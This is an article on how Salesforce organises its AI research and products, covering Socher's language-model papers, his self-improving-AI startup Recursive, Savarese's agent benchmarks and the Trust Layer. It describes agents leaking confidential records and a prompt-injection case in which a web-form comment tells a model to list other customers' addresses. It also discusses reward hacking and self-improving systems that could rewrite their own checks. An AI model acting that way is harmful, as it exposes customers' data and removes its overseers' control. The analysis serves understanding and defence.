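# AI leadership at Salesforce under Benioff, Socher, Shih, Savarese and Xiong

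## How AI is led at Salesforce, and Richard Socher's work as chief scientist

Salesforce is an American software company based in San Francisco. Marc Benioff, a former Oracle executive, founded it in 1999 with Parker Harris, Dave Moellenhoff and Frank Dominguez, and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. It sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's customer records and runs its sales, service and marketing work. Companies subscribe to the software and use it over the internet. In its 2026 fiscal year Salesforce took in $41.5 billion and employed about 83,000 people.

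Those records are why AI matters to the company. A sales department's records show which inquiries led to orders, and a statistical model can learn from them which new inquiries deserve a call. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write and answer questions. But it is of little use to a complaints desk until it can look up what the customer bought. Salesforce began selling AI features under the name Einstein in 2016. In autumn 2024 it launched Agentforce, a platform for AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out steps in other software.

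Under Benioff, authority over AI at Salesforce is divided between research and products. A chief scientist heads the research laboratory, now called Salesforce AI Research, which publishes papers and builds models. A separate executive heads AI products and is responsible for what customers buy. At first the product side had only a general manager for Einstein. In 2023 Salesforce created a larger post, head of a unit called Salesforce AI.

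| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Richard Socher, chief scientist | 2016 to July 2020 |
| Research | No chief scientist; Caiming Xiong appears to have run the laboratory | July 2020 to April 2021 |
| Research | Silvio Savarese, chief scientist | April 2021 to the present (December 2026) |
| AI products | General managers of Einstein, at first John Ball | 2016 to 2023 |
| AI products | Clara Shih, chief executive of Salesforce AI | 2023 to November 2024 |
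| AI products | Adam Evans | from late 2024 |
| AI products | Madhav Thattai | by early 2026 |

### MetaMind and the laboratory

Richard Socher, born in Dresden in 1983, finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2014. By then he had worked on ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures used to train a generation of vision systems, and on GloVe, a method for turning words into lists of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists.

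That same year Socher founded MetaMind, which sold tools for training neural networks on a customer's own pictures and text. It launched in December 2014 with $8 million from Benioff and the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Salesforce bought the company in April 2016. Socher became chief scientist, and the MetaMind team became the core of a new laboratory, then called Salesforce Research.

Some of MetaMind's technology went into Einstein, mainly as services that let developers classify images and text. But the laboratory's reputation came from its published research on language, mostly from two papers written during Socher's time there.

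### DecaNLP: ten tasks in one format

In 2018, language researchers usually built a separate model for each task, such as translation, summarization or sentiment classification. Bryan McCann, Nitish Shirish Keskar, Caiming Xiong and Socher proposed a way around this in *The Natural Language Decathlon* (DecaNLP). They rewrote ten tasks so that every example consisted of a question, a context and an answer.

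For sentiment, the context is a film review, the question asks whether the review is positive or negative, and the answer is one of those words. For translation, the context is an English sentence, the question asks for its German translation, and the answer is the German. The other eight tasks were

- answering questions about a passage
- summarizing news
- judging whether one sentence follows from another
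- working out who did what to whom in a sentence
- extracting relations between named things
- tracking a customer's requests in a dialogue
- turning questions into database queries
- deciding what a pronoun refers to

One network handled all ten, with no separate part for any task. It read the question and the context together and produced the answer a word at a time. At each step it mixed three sources of words:

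$$p(w) = \gamma\,p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-\gamma)\left[\lambda\,p_{\text{context}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{question}}(w)\right]$$

The first term is the probability of writing *w* from a general vocabulary. The other two are the probabilities of copying it from the context or from the question. The network learned to compute the weights γ and λ, which lie between 0 and 1, for each word. Copying from the question let the network classify text without a fixed list of labels, since the question contained the words "positive" and "negative".

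Each task kept its usual measure, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the ten scores added up to a "decaScore" of at most 1,000. A plain sequence-to-sequence network, the standard design for translation at the time, scored 513.6 when trained on all ten tasks. The new network scored 590.5 when trained on passage questions first and then on all ten tasks. Much of the gain came from passage questions, where the score rose from 47.5 to 74.4. The older design did slightly better on summaries. On pronouns the new network scored 48.7, about what random guessing would give, because the question offered two candidates. A later version with better word representations and a different training schedule reached a decaScore of 609.0.

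The sum is a crude measure because it counts a point of translation quality, where good systems of the day scored in the twenties or thirties, the same as a point of accuracy in sorting reviews. Still, the result showed that one set of weights could handle ten tasks and select among them based on an instruction in English.

Biographical notes for Socher's public appearances have listed prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions to a language model, among his inventions. Amazon (2026) makes a more modest claim in a press release about his present company, crediting the company's founding team with helping to drive "major advances" in the field. These claims have some basis. McCann and colleagues found that their network still worked when they changed the sentiment question to ask whether a review was happy or angry, words it had not seen in that role. OpenAI's researchers cited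 the work in their 2019 paper on GPT-2 as a demonstration that one model could infer its task from text in this format.

DecaNLP was a forerunner of prompt engineering, but it did not invent the practice. Its network had trained on labeled examples of every task, mostly with the task's question in a set form. Each task had thousands of examples except the pronoun task, which had only 80. Prompt engineering as people now practice it means getting new behavior out of a finished model by changing only the words, and that became a general practice only with GPT-3 in 2020. DecaNLP's question-answering format was also not new in 2018. *Ask Me Anything*, a 2015 paper from Socher's own group at MetaMind, had already argued that most language tasks can be cast as question answering.

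### CTRL: steering a model with a code

By 2019 language models could write fluent paragraphs, but a user had little say in what kind of paragraph came out. Keskar, McCann, Lav Varshney, Xiong and Socher addressed this in *CTRL*, a paper and model of September 2019. An ordinary language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. CTRL adds a control code *c*, a label for the kind of text wanted:

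$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Here *x* is the whole text, *x<sub>i</sub>* its *i*-th word or word piece, and *x<sub><i</sub>* everything before that. The codes required no hand labeling, because they were based on the source of each text. A product review carried the code for reviews, often with its star rating, and a post from a discussion forum carried the name of the forum. Every training passage began with its code, so the model learned which words tend to follow each code.

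CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and trained on about 140 gigabytes of text. In one of the paper's examples, the model was given the words "A knife" and the code for horror, and it continued with a scene in which the narrator jumps as the knife hits. With the code for reviews, it wrote that a knife is a tool and that this one does the job well. Bayes' rule can also be used with the model to find the codes most likely to have produced a given text, which indicates what sort of source the text resembles.

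In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Salesforce released all of CTRL, a slightly larger model, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model. Keskar and colleagues argued in the paper that openness and replication are central to science, and that people who study the risks of such models need access to them. They also thought that control and source attribution could help in understanding generated text. Before the release they consulted the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, and worked through scenarios of abuse. They planned to monitor how people used the model afterward, and they attached a code of conduct that ruled out uses promoting violence or hate.

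A code of conduct cannot stop anyone who has already downloaded the weights from misusing the model, so the decision rested on a guess that the harm would be small. That guess seems to have been right for models of that size, since OpenAI released its full GPT-2 in November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse by then. The technique lost favor as users came to prefer describing what they want in ordinary sentences to choosing from a fixed list of codes.

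### You.com

Socher left Salesforce in July 2020 to start You.com with McCann, DecaNLP's lead author. Benioff, who had bought the web address you.com in 1996, was among the investors when the company opened its search engine to the public in November 2021. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, You.com added a chatbot that drew on live web results, before the larger search engines did.

You.com was early but did not win the consumer market. It began turning toward AI tools in 2023, and by 2025 its main business was selling web search to other companies' AI systems, which can read thousands of long extracts, while a person sees ten links. It raised $100 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

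### Recursive

Socher's next company, Recursive, aims at recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to produce better AI, which then does that research better. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

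Accounts differ on when Recursive Superintelligence began. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startup Recursive Superintelligence Secures $650M* gives 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) gives early 2026, and The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) suggests about January of that year. The founders may have started working together before they set up the company, which would explain the different dates.

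Recursive had eight founders, including Socher. Crowdfund Insider also lists Tim Rocktäschel, Jeff Clune, Josh Tobin and Tim Shi, and The Next Web adds Yuandong Tian, a former director at Meta's research laboratory. Xiong also went from Salesforce to Recursive. When the company launched publicly in May 2026, it had $650 million in funding, a valuation of $4.65 billion, fewer than 30 employees and no product. GV, the venture fund of Google's parent company, and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part.

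In July 2026 Recursive signed a multi-year agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud for $410 million, almost two-thirds of what it had raised in May. In Amazon's announcement, Socher said the system could already "outperform years of human optimization" and that this advantage would compound as the research loops ran on their own.

Socher (2026) described the system, called the Eureka Machine, in a July 1 talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. It works in a loop, in which it proposes a change, writes the code for it and runs an experiment. It then checks whether any gain is real by ruling out chance variation and "reward hacks", where a program raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. It uses what it learns to choose the next experiment. The system runs many such threads at once and combines the promising ones.

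Recursive's first results came from three public benchmarks. In the first, based on a small language model called nanochat, each candidate design gets five minutes of training. The score is bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Dozens of people with hundreds of AI agents had reached 0.9372. Recursive's system reached 0.9109, averaged over ten random starting points, after a day or two of searching. Its most interesting find was a lookup table for pairs and triples of neighboring words, which takes little compute and feeds into the model's attention layers. Earlier research had used similar approaches, so this was more a good choice of technique than a discovery.

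The second benchmark, the NanoGPT speedrun, measures how long a small model takes to reach a set level of accuracy on eight graphics processors. After 83 record-setting human contributions, the time stood at 79.7 seconds, and Recursive reported 77.5. The third, SOL-ExecBench, scores 235 kernels, the low-level programs that run on a graphics processor. A score of 0.5 matches a well-optimized standard version, and 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware. The mean score rose from the previous best of 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18 percent of the remaining gap to that limit.

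The system beat the best existing entry on all three, without specialists who had spent their careers writing such kernels. Whether it outdid "years" of human work depends on how one counts. The speedrun gain is 2.2 seconds, under 3 percent, which Socher described on his slide as similar to or larger than recent human contributions. It is one more good entry on a list of 83, though the system reached it quickly. Socher said the team had worked with Nvidia to look for reward hacks in the kernels and that nearly all the results held up. Nvidia knows its own chips better than anyone, but it is also an investor in Recursive.

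Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 unattended runs on a version of the same speedrun, with 18 leading models and up to eight days per run. The company was still not strongly convinced that methods found this way would scale up or be used in real model training.

Recursive responded in October 2026 with Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small group of staff working with AI agents built it in less than four months without starting from an existing model. Flint is fast because it uses only 2.5 billion of its 40 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The Eureka Machine arrived at those proportions by testing variations on a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

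It also worked on quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. Contrary to common practice, it compressed the output layer to 4 bits, then recovered lost performance by training the compressed model to learn from the full-precision one. This took nearly half as many training steps as the team's baseline method, and the final model stayed within 0.7 points of the original across the company's tests. Recursive reports that Flint leads models of its type with under 50 billion parameters on several agentic coding benchmarks, but acknowledges that Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models.

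Flint is better evidence than the speedruns because it is a whole model that people can download and try. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, presents it as the company's first step toward self-improving superintelligence. It is harder to tell how large a step it is, because people chose the goal and worked alongside the system. Measuring how much the system added would require a comparison with the same team working without it.

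None of this is recursive self-improvement yet by Socher's definition. In the July talk, he reserved that term for an AI that recognizes its own shortcomings, has "full access over everything" from its first training to the software around it, and updates all of itself in its next version. He calls it autoresearch when a system improves another, smaller model. He described autoresearch as an important milestone but not recursive self-improvement.

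### Objections, and Socher on safety

That definition also describes what critics fear. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Critics worry about losing control, because a system that can rewrite its own training can also rewrite any check that people have built into it, and a mistake in one version can pass to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic also warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it, as Perrigo (2026) notes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*.

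Salvaggio instead doubts the evidence, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. His example is Anthropic. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, the evaluation group METR estimated that a year of the company's recent progress would previously have taken two years, and attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI help with code. Shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Recursive has published more of its method than Anthropic, and anyone can test Flint, but Recursive has the same commercial interest in appearing to close the self-improvement loop.

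In public, Socher has mostly talked about AI's benefits. In the July talk he argued that more technology can solve any material problem, and that science is running short of people to work on its many specialties, so automating discovery will let more people flourish. His book *The Eureka Machine*, published in September 2026, also argues at length that AI will speed up science. He has said little about safety. Recursive describes its work as AI that runs experiments on how to "safely improve itself", and in Amazon's announcement Socher made the promise conditional on closing the loop "properly".

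The concrete safeguard in the July talk is the validation step, which catches false gains. It is worth having, since a research system that accepted false gains would be useless. But it only tests whether a change raised a score, and a change that produces a real gain can still make the next version harder to control. Socher lists survival and replication last among the ten "spaces of intelligence" in which he sees room for machines to grow. For anyone worried about control, that space most needs a limit, and checking for reward hacks does not provide one.

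## Research under Silvio Savarese and Caiming Xiong

Salesforce appointed Silvio Savarese, a computer-vision professor at Stanford, as chief scientist in April 2021, nine months after Socher left. Savarese had worked on how machines recognize three-dimensional scenes, and on robots, including one built in 2018 to move considerately among people. Little of this work involved language or sales records. Caiming Xiong, who had come to Salesforce from MetaMind and co-written DecaNLP and CTRL with Socher, provided continuity.

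Salesforce describes Savarese's job as setting the laboratory's scientific direction and the company's long-term AI strategy. Xiong managed research teams and their links to products. The Org's career profile, *Caiming Xiong*, lists his promotions from director to senior director to vice president of AI research and applied AI, and its heading gives his later rank of senior vice president. It credits him with building a pipeline between researchers and product teams. Both men co-authored most of the laboratory's main papers, so readers cannot tell from the papers which of them contributed which ideas.

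Xiong probably left Salesforce between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, though there is no firm public date. A paper from August 2025 still listed him at Salesforce. By May 12, 2026, he was at the San Francisco office of Recursive, a six-month-old company he co-founded, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

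Savarese still leads the laboratory. Its website lists three people under him: Itai Asseo for incubation and brand strategy, Audrey Cook for operations, and Sridhar Raghavan for product management. None of them has Xiong's old research title. Some model work now seems to happen elsewhere in the company, since Salesforce's *Carson S. Kahn* introduces a head of foundation models in a unit called AI Labs.

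### From general models to business agents

The best-known early work under Savarese was CodeGen, a family of open models that write computer code, which Erik Nijkamp and colleagues released in 2022. The largest had 16.1 billion parameters. A user could build a program over several turns, for example by asking first for a pattern that matches email addresses, then for a search of some text with that pattern, and then for the part before the @ sign. The model wrote a few lines at each turn, using everything written so far as input. The team split 115 problems into steps like these, and the models did better on them than when given the whole specification at once. Coding assistants have long since surpassed CodeGen, but working in turns became the normal way to use them.

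In 2024 the laboratory was still releasing general resources such as MINT-1T, an open collection of text and images with a trillion tokens. That year it also released xLAM, a series of models trained for "function calling", which means producing a correctly formed request to another program. Agents need this skill to look up an order or change an address. From 2025 on, the laboratory's most visible work was on building and testing agents for business software. Savarese explained this focus in a 2026 Salesforce announcement, saying that the problems that matter most to businesses "don't live at the model level anymore".

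Salesforce has not given up making models, though. In September 2026 it described one of its own for business agents in *Salesforce Koa* (2026).

### Enterprise General Intelligence

Savarese calls the goal Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI). At a 2025 press briefing that VentureBeat covered, he defined it as AI agents built for business that are both capable, meaning they can do difficult tasks, and consistent, meaning they do those tasks properly every time.

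A language model may pass a bar exam and then get a simple riddle wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, named this unevenness "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Goldman (2025), in *Wanted*, gives an example from Savarese's team. A man must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat that holds him and three other things. He can take everything in one trip. A ChatGPT model released in 2024 answered with seven crossings, apparently because it drew on the famous version of the puzzle, in which the boat holds only one thing besides the man.

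Small lapses matter more in business because the work comes in long chains. If an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing ten in a row is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

An agent would need to get about 99 percent of steps right to finish nine out of ten such jobs. But real steps are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, which raises the share of jobs it finishes, or miss the mistake and build on it, so that one early error spoils several later steps.

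A single average also hides how the failures are spread. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60 percent of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60 percent chance on every task. Both score 60 percent. A measure called pass^k separates them by asking how often an agent gets the same task right *k* times running:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of success on task *i*. With *k* = 8, the first agent scores 60 percent and the second scores under 2 percent. A company could use the first agent immediately by giving it only the tasks it can do, but it could not safely let the second do any task unsupervised.

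Savarese is right to want two measurements. He also told Goldman that EGI is much easier to establish than artificial general intelligence, whose criteria keep changing. That claim is less convincing because he set no threshold for either measurement, so a company could announce at any time that it had reached EGI.

The laboratory has only partly followed its own advice to measure repeated success. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, lists pass^k, which measures repeated success, among the metrics for CRMArena, the laboratory's first test of agents on customer records. It lists task completion and confidentiality for the successor, CRMArena-Pro, but no measure of repeated success.

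### CRMArena-Pro

CRMArena covered only customer service. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), released in May 2025, added sales and the preparation of price quotes. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate data for two fictional companies, one selling to other businesses (B2B) and one to consumers (B2C). They loaded 29,101 records for the B2B company and 54,569 for the B2C company into working Salesforce accounts, then hired professionals with CRM experience to try some of the tasks and rate the data's realism. About two-thirds rated the B2B data realistic or highly realistic, and 62.3 percent said the same of the B2C data. Huang and colleagues call this strong support, though about a third of the experts did not rate the data as realistic.

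The test has 19 tasks, which fall under four skills:

- querying the database and calculating from the results
- finding answers in text, such as help articles and transcripts of sales calls
- carrying out a workflow, such as sending a case to the right queue
- checking compliance with policy, such as whether the products on a quote can go together

Each task has 100 questions per company, and another 480 questions test confidentiality, for a total of 4,280. The agents could search the records with one query language for exact database queries and another for keywords. They worked in a loop called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result.

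In the one-turn version the agent receives the full request at the start. In the other version, a second language model plays a user with a set personality who lets out the details bit by bit, so the agent has to ask for what is missing. These were the average scores, in percent, for four of the nine models:

| Model | B2B, one turn | B2B, several turns | B2C, one turn | B2C, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
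| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |
| o1 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 49.5 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 20.0 |

The paper's summary gives a fall from 58 percent to 35 percent, but the first figure comes from the consumer company and the second from the business one. Within a single company, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19 points in the business case and 28 in the consumer case.

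Scores also varied widely by skill. In one turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 83 percent of workflow tasks right for the B2B company and 90 percent for the B2C company, but only about 35 percent of the text tasks. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its failed conversations. In nine, the agent never collected all the information it needed, and in one, the simulated user was at fault. Models that asked more questions generally scored higher.

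The confidentiality questions asked for information a customer should not receive, such as another customer's phone number, internal performance figures or unpublished pricing rules. The agent was supposed to refuse, and GPT-4o judged whether it did. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3 percent of the time. The team then told the agents explicitly to decline such requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4 to 24.2 percent in one-turn B2B conversations, while its score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8 to 33.1 percent. GPT-4o mini reached 62.9 percent refusals without doing worse on the ordinary tasks, but it had completed only 8.5 percent of them before the change. The instruction barely changed how often the open Llama models refused, and one of them got slightly better at the ordinary tasks.

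The near-zero refusal rate is alarming, but the standard instructions had not told the agents that anything was secret. In a real deployment, access permissions should also keep a customer-facing agent from reading most of those records. The second result is more worrying because even agents explicitly told to protect confidential data failed to refuse most of the time, so a company that relied on instructions alone would leak data.

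### MCP-Universe

CRMArena-Pro keeps agents inside Salesforce. In August 2025 Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Universe*, tested them on other companies' live services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way for a language model to connect to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through it is an MCP server. Luo and colleagues used 11 real servers with 133 tools and wrote 231 tasks by hand:

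| Area | Main server | Tasks | GPT-5's success, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searching | Google Search | 55 | 45.45% |
| Location navigation | Google Maps | 45 | 33.33% |
| Financial analysis | Yahoo Finance | 40 | 67.50% |
| Browser automation | Playwright | 39 | 35.90% |
| Repository management | GitHub | 33 | 30.30% |
| 3D design | Blender | 19 | 52.63% |

Programs check the answers, because another language model would lack current information such as today's flight price or tomorrow's weather. Some checks compare the output with a fixed answer, others fetch the current answer during grading, and a few test only the format. A task counts as completed only if the agent passes every check.

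GPT-5 had the best overall score at 43.72 percent, ahead of Grok-4 at 33.33 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 at 29.44 percent. The listing for the version of *MCP-Universe* at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives GPT-5's score as 44.16 percent. The best open model, GLM-4.5, scored 24.68 percent. GPT-5 passed about 60 percent of the individual checks, so many of its failures were near misses.

Much of the trouble was with unfamiliar tools. Yahoo Finance's server, for instance, returns a price only if the start and end dates differ, but models kept entering the same date for both. Irrelevant tools also hurt performance. With seven servers connected at once, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map tasks fell from 22 to 11 percent.

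The scores are low partly because Luo and colleagues discarded any task that a model could do without the tools or could solve consistently within five tries. The benchmark therefore measures how agents do on tasks chosen to be hard for the models of mid-2025. A typical office day would also include many easier tasks like the ones they discarded.

### Scores in 2026

Both sets of scores are now old. CRMArena-Pro seems to have no published results for 2026 models. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed only one model for MCP-Universe, DeepSeek-V3.2, at 45.9 percent.

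A newer test, *CRM-Agent-Bench*, published in October 2026, gives a better idea of current agents. It has 555 tasks across nine areas of business software, in which the agent changes records while holding a conversation. An agent passes a task only if it gets the right result, takes an acceptable route and follows policy. Sixteen systems scored between 64.32 and 83.60 percent. The tasks differ from those of CRMArena-Pro, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the weakest of the sixteen did better on this strict multi-turn test than the best model of May 2025 did on the easier one-turn version of CRMArena-Pro. Agents can now do most of this work, although the best system still failed about one task in six.

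The causes of failure have shifted too. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested 20 leading models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real servers, and by February it no longer described the mechanics of using tools as the main obstacle. Among the top models, nearly two-thirds of the remaining failures were errors in thinking that more practice with date fields will not fix, such as stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from what the tools returned.

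### A vendor writing its own tests

Salesforce sells the kind of agent that these benchmarks test, but neither benchmark flatters its products. Both test other companies' models in simple agent loops, not Agentforce, and the models mostly fail.

In an essay for Salesforce, Savarese reported that agents succeeded less than 65 percent of the time on the original CRMArena, even with guidance. He concluded that businesses need systems built for them, not just general-purpose models. Salesforce has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such systems. The benchmarks support his claim that general models were not reliable enough in 2025, but they don't show whether a system built for businesses, such as Agentforce, would do better, because no Agentforce score is publicly available.

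The laboratory has partly addressed concerns about its benchmarks by putting the CRMArena-Pro data and the code for both CRMArena-Pro and MCP-Universe online, so anyone can rerun the tests or object to a question. The MCP-Universe website also invites others to submit results. DeepSeek, which has no stake in Salesforce's market, published its own MCP-Universe score, and *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on making tool use safer, also used the benchmark.

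Reusing a benchmark can also reveal its faults. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) used 30 questions from CRMArena to test whether agents could cite the records behind their answers. CRMArena publishes the correct answers without those records, so the *AppSci-Bench* team had to reconstruct them approximately. An agent could therefore have scored well on CRMArena by reaching the right number from the wrong evidence, which matters to a manager who has to defend that number.

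The newest tests are less open. *CRM-Agent-Bench* thanks Huan Wang and Shelby Heinecke, who worked on xLAM at Salesforce, so it probably comes from the company or people close to it. *Salesforce Koa* reports its most decisive result on an internal set of tool calls, which outsiders cannot check.

### eVerse, AI Foundry and the route to products

On November 14, 2025, the laboratory introduced eVerse, a simulated business. Like a benchmark, it can show where agents fail, but it can also train them. Agents handle thousands of conversations, including cases that hardly appear in ordinary training data, and feedback rewards good outcomes and penalizes mistakes. Salesforce used eVerse to stress-test Agentforce Voice, which talks to customers by phone. It also used eVerse in a pilot with billing agents for the contact center of UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco.

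An agent may learn to do well in the simulation but fail on real calls, for example if the simulated callers are more patient or more articulate than real patients. Salesforce credits eVerse with improving capability and consistency, but its 2026 announcement includes no before-and-after figures and no results from the hospital.

That announcement, dated March 26, 2026, launched AI Foundry, a program in which researchers develop new features with selected customers and universities. Simulation (eVerse) is the most advanced of its three areas of work.

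"Ambient intelligence" refers to software that follows what is happening and offers help before anyone asks. At a press briefing, the team showed a prototype that listened to a sales call and displayed talking points within about a second. Other companies have sold similar assistants for years, but one built into the CRM system could draw directly on the customer's history.

The last area concerns agents that deal with other companies' agents. If a buyer's agent asks a seller's agent for a discount, for example, someone has to decide what each may agree to, who is bound by the result and what record is kept. The laboratory has developed "agent cards" for such exchanges and is working with Salesforce's lawyers and ethics office on rules for automated negotiation. This is the least finished of the three areas and the one where a mistake could harm a customer most, since the agent may be making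 promises on the company's behalf.

Savarese told reporters that EGI is the company's "true north star for 2026-2027" (Semjonova, *EGI Is Our True North Star*). The evidence that Salesforce's research reaches customers comes almost entirely from Salesforce itself. The clearest example is the Atlas Reasoning Engine, the part of Agentforce that plans what an agent does next. Savarese says in his essay that it began in the laboratory. If so, the laboratory contributed to the center of the company's main AI product, which is more than most corporate laboratories can claim. The use of eVerse on Agentforce Voice is a second example, though neither shows how much the research improved the product.

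### The UN panel

In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed Savarese to its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly had created the panel the previous August to summarize the scientific evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its yearly report is meant to inform policy without prescribing any.

Candidates applied through an open call. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The disclosure rule is relevant to an executive whose company sells AI agents.

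In his Salesforce biography, Savarese says he is committed to "responsible AI governance globally". His more detailed public remarks on risk concern unreliable agents. In the essay on EGI, he warned that an agent's mistakes can lose a company revenue and damage its customer relationships, and he compared deploying an untested agent to flying an aircraft that hasn't been stress-tested. He seems to have said little in public about deliberate misuse or about people losing control of very capable systems.

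## Clara Shih's tenure as head of AI products, and her successors

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Salesforce made Clara Shih chief executive of Salesforce AI, in charge of its AI products. Shih had joined the company in 2006, left to found the startup Hearsay Social, and returned in 2020 to run Service Cloud, the company's customer-service software.

When Salesforce (2023) interviewed Shih that May, she described a new organization meant to speed up AI work "across the company". It would bring together Einstein, the CRM applications and Data Cloud (later renamed Data 360), which combines a company's customer data from many sources. She put safety first because almost every customer she met feared leaking data, and many had blocked their staff from using ChatGPT. She also wanted AI to remove particular bottlenecks, for instance by drafting sales emails or summarizing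 support cases. She expected bigger changes in the longer run, and her team was already prototyping autonomous agents.

Shih's title of chief executive sounds grander than the post was, since Salesforce also gave it to the heads of Slack, Tableau and Service Cloud. She did not run the research laboratory, and many of the language models behind her products came from other companies. She presented the use of outside models as a strength. Customers could use an outside model, Salesforce's or their own, since it was "too soon to call a winner". That was a sound judgment in 2023, because the leading model has changed many times since then.

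### One request through the Trust Layer

Salesforce announced the Trust Layer in June 2023 to address the fear of leaks. The software sits between a company's customer records and the language model, for example when a support employee asks Einstein to draft a reply to a customer whose replacement router has not arrived.

1. The software fetches the order, the delivery status and any relevant help articles, and inserts them into a prompt. It uses the employee's own permissions, so the draft cannot draw on records the employee may not open. This protects little if the company has given its staff too much access, and the records may be out of date.
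2. It looks for personal details, such as names and card numbers, and replaces them with placeholders. The outside provider then sees only the placeholders. The detector can miss details in an unusual format, or a remark that identifies someone without a name.
3. It adds standing instructions and sends the prompt to the outside model, whose provider has agreed not to keep the text or train on it. This addresses the worry that made companies block ChatGPT, but customers have to take the provider's word for it.
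4. When the draft comes back, a second model scores it for toxicity, such as hate or threats, and the software restores the personal details. A polite falsehood, such as a made-up delivery date, gets a good score.
5. The software logs the prompt, the reply, the score and what the employee did with the draft. The log helps the company find out what went wrong, but only afterward.

None of these steps verifies that the answer is true. Giving the model the real order makes it less likely to invent details, but in 2023 the main check on a wrong answer was the employee who read the draft before sending it.

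The other large gap is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in data that the model will read. An attacker could submit a web form with a comment telling the model to list other customers' addresses. The first step would fetch that comment like any other record, and a language model cannot reliably tell a record from a command. Standing instructions help only partly. In CRMArena-Pro, the laboratory found that agents told to protect confidential data often disclosed it. In 2025 outside researchers reported a serious flaw of this kind in Agentforce, which Salesforce fixed by restricting where agents can send data.

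### From assistant to agent

An Agentforce agent can deal with a customer directly and choose what to do, without an employee reading its drafts. Older chatbots followed a script of menus. Einstein Copilot, the assistant Salesforce released in early 2024, assisted an employee who started each conversation and saw the result.

A company sets up an agent by listing topics, such as late deliveries, and giving each topic instructions and permitted actions. When the router complaint arrives, the agent matches it to a topic and picks an action, perhaps looking up the parcel. It reads the result, then either replies or picks another action, such as ordering a second router. The company gives the agent its own account, whose permissions limit the damage the agent can do if it is mistaken or manipulated.

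Rules also determine when the agent hands a conversation over to a person. A company might require this when a customer asks for a person, when a refund exceeds a certain amount, or when no topic fits the request. The model may not always follow a rule written as a sentence in the agent's instructions. Salesforce has since added ways to write such steps as fixed logic, which is safer for refunds but gives up some of the flexibility that customers were paying for.

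In early documentation for Agentforce, Salesforce said it had turned off masking for agents because replacing personal details with placeholders made the agents less accurate. To protect those details, the agents relied on permissions and the provider's promise not to keep any data.

### Shih's departure and work since

Shih left in November 2024, two months after discussing Agentforce on stage at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. Martin's *Salesforce AI CEO Joins Meta* credits her with leading Agentforce's development. Semjonova's *Salesforce Loses Its Head of Agentforce* gives most of the credit to Adam Evans, who joined in October 2023 as senior vice president of product for the AI platform. Both accounts may be right, since Shih ran the unit and Evans ran product work inside it.

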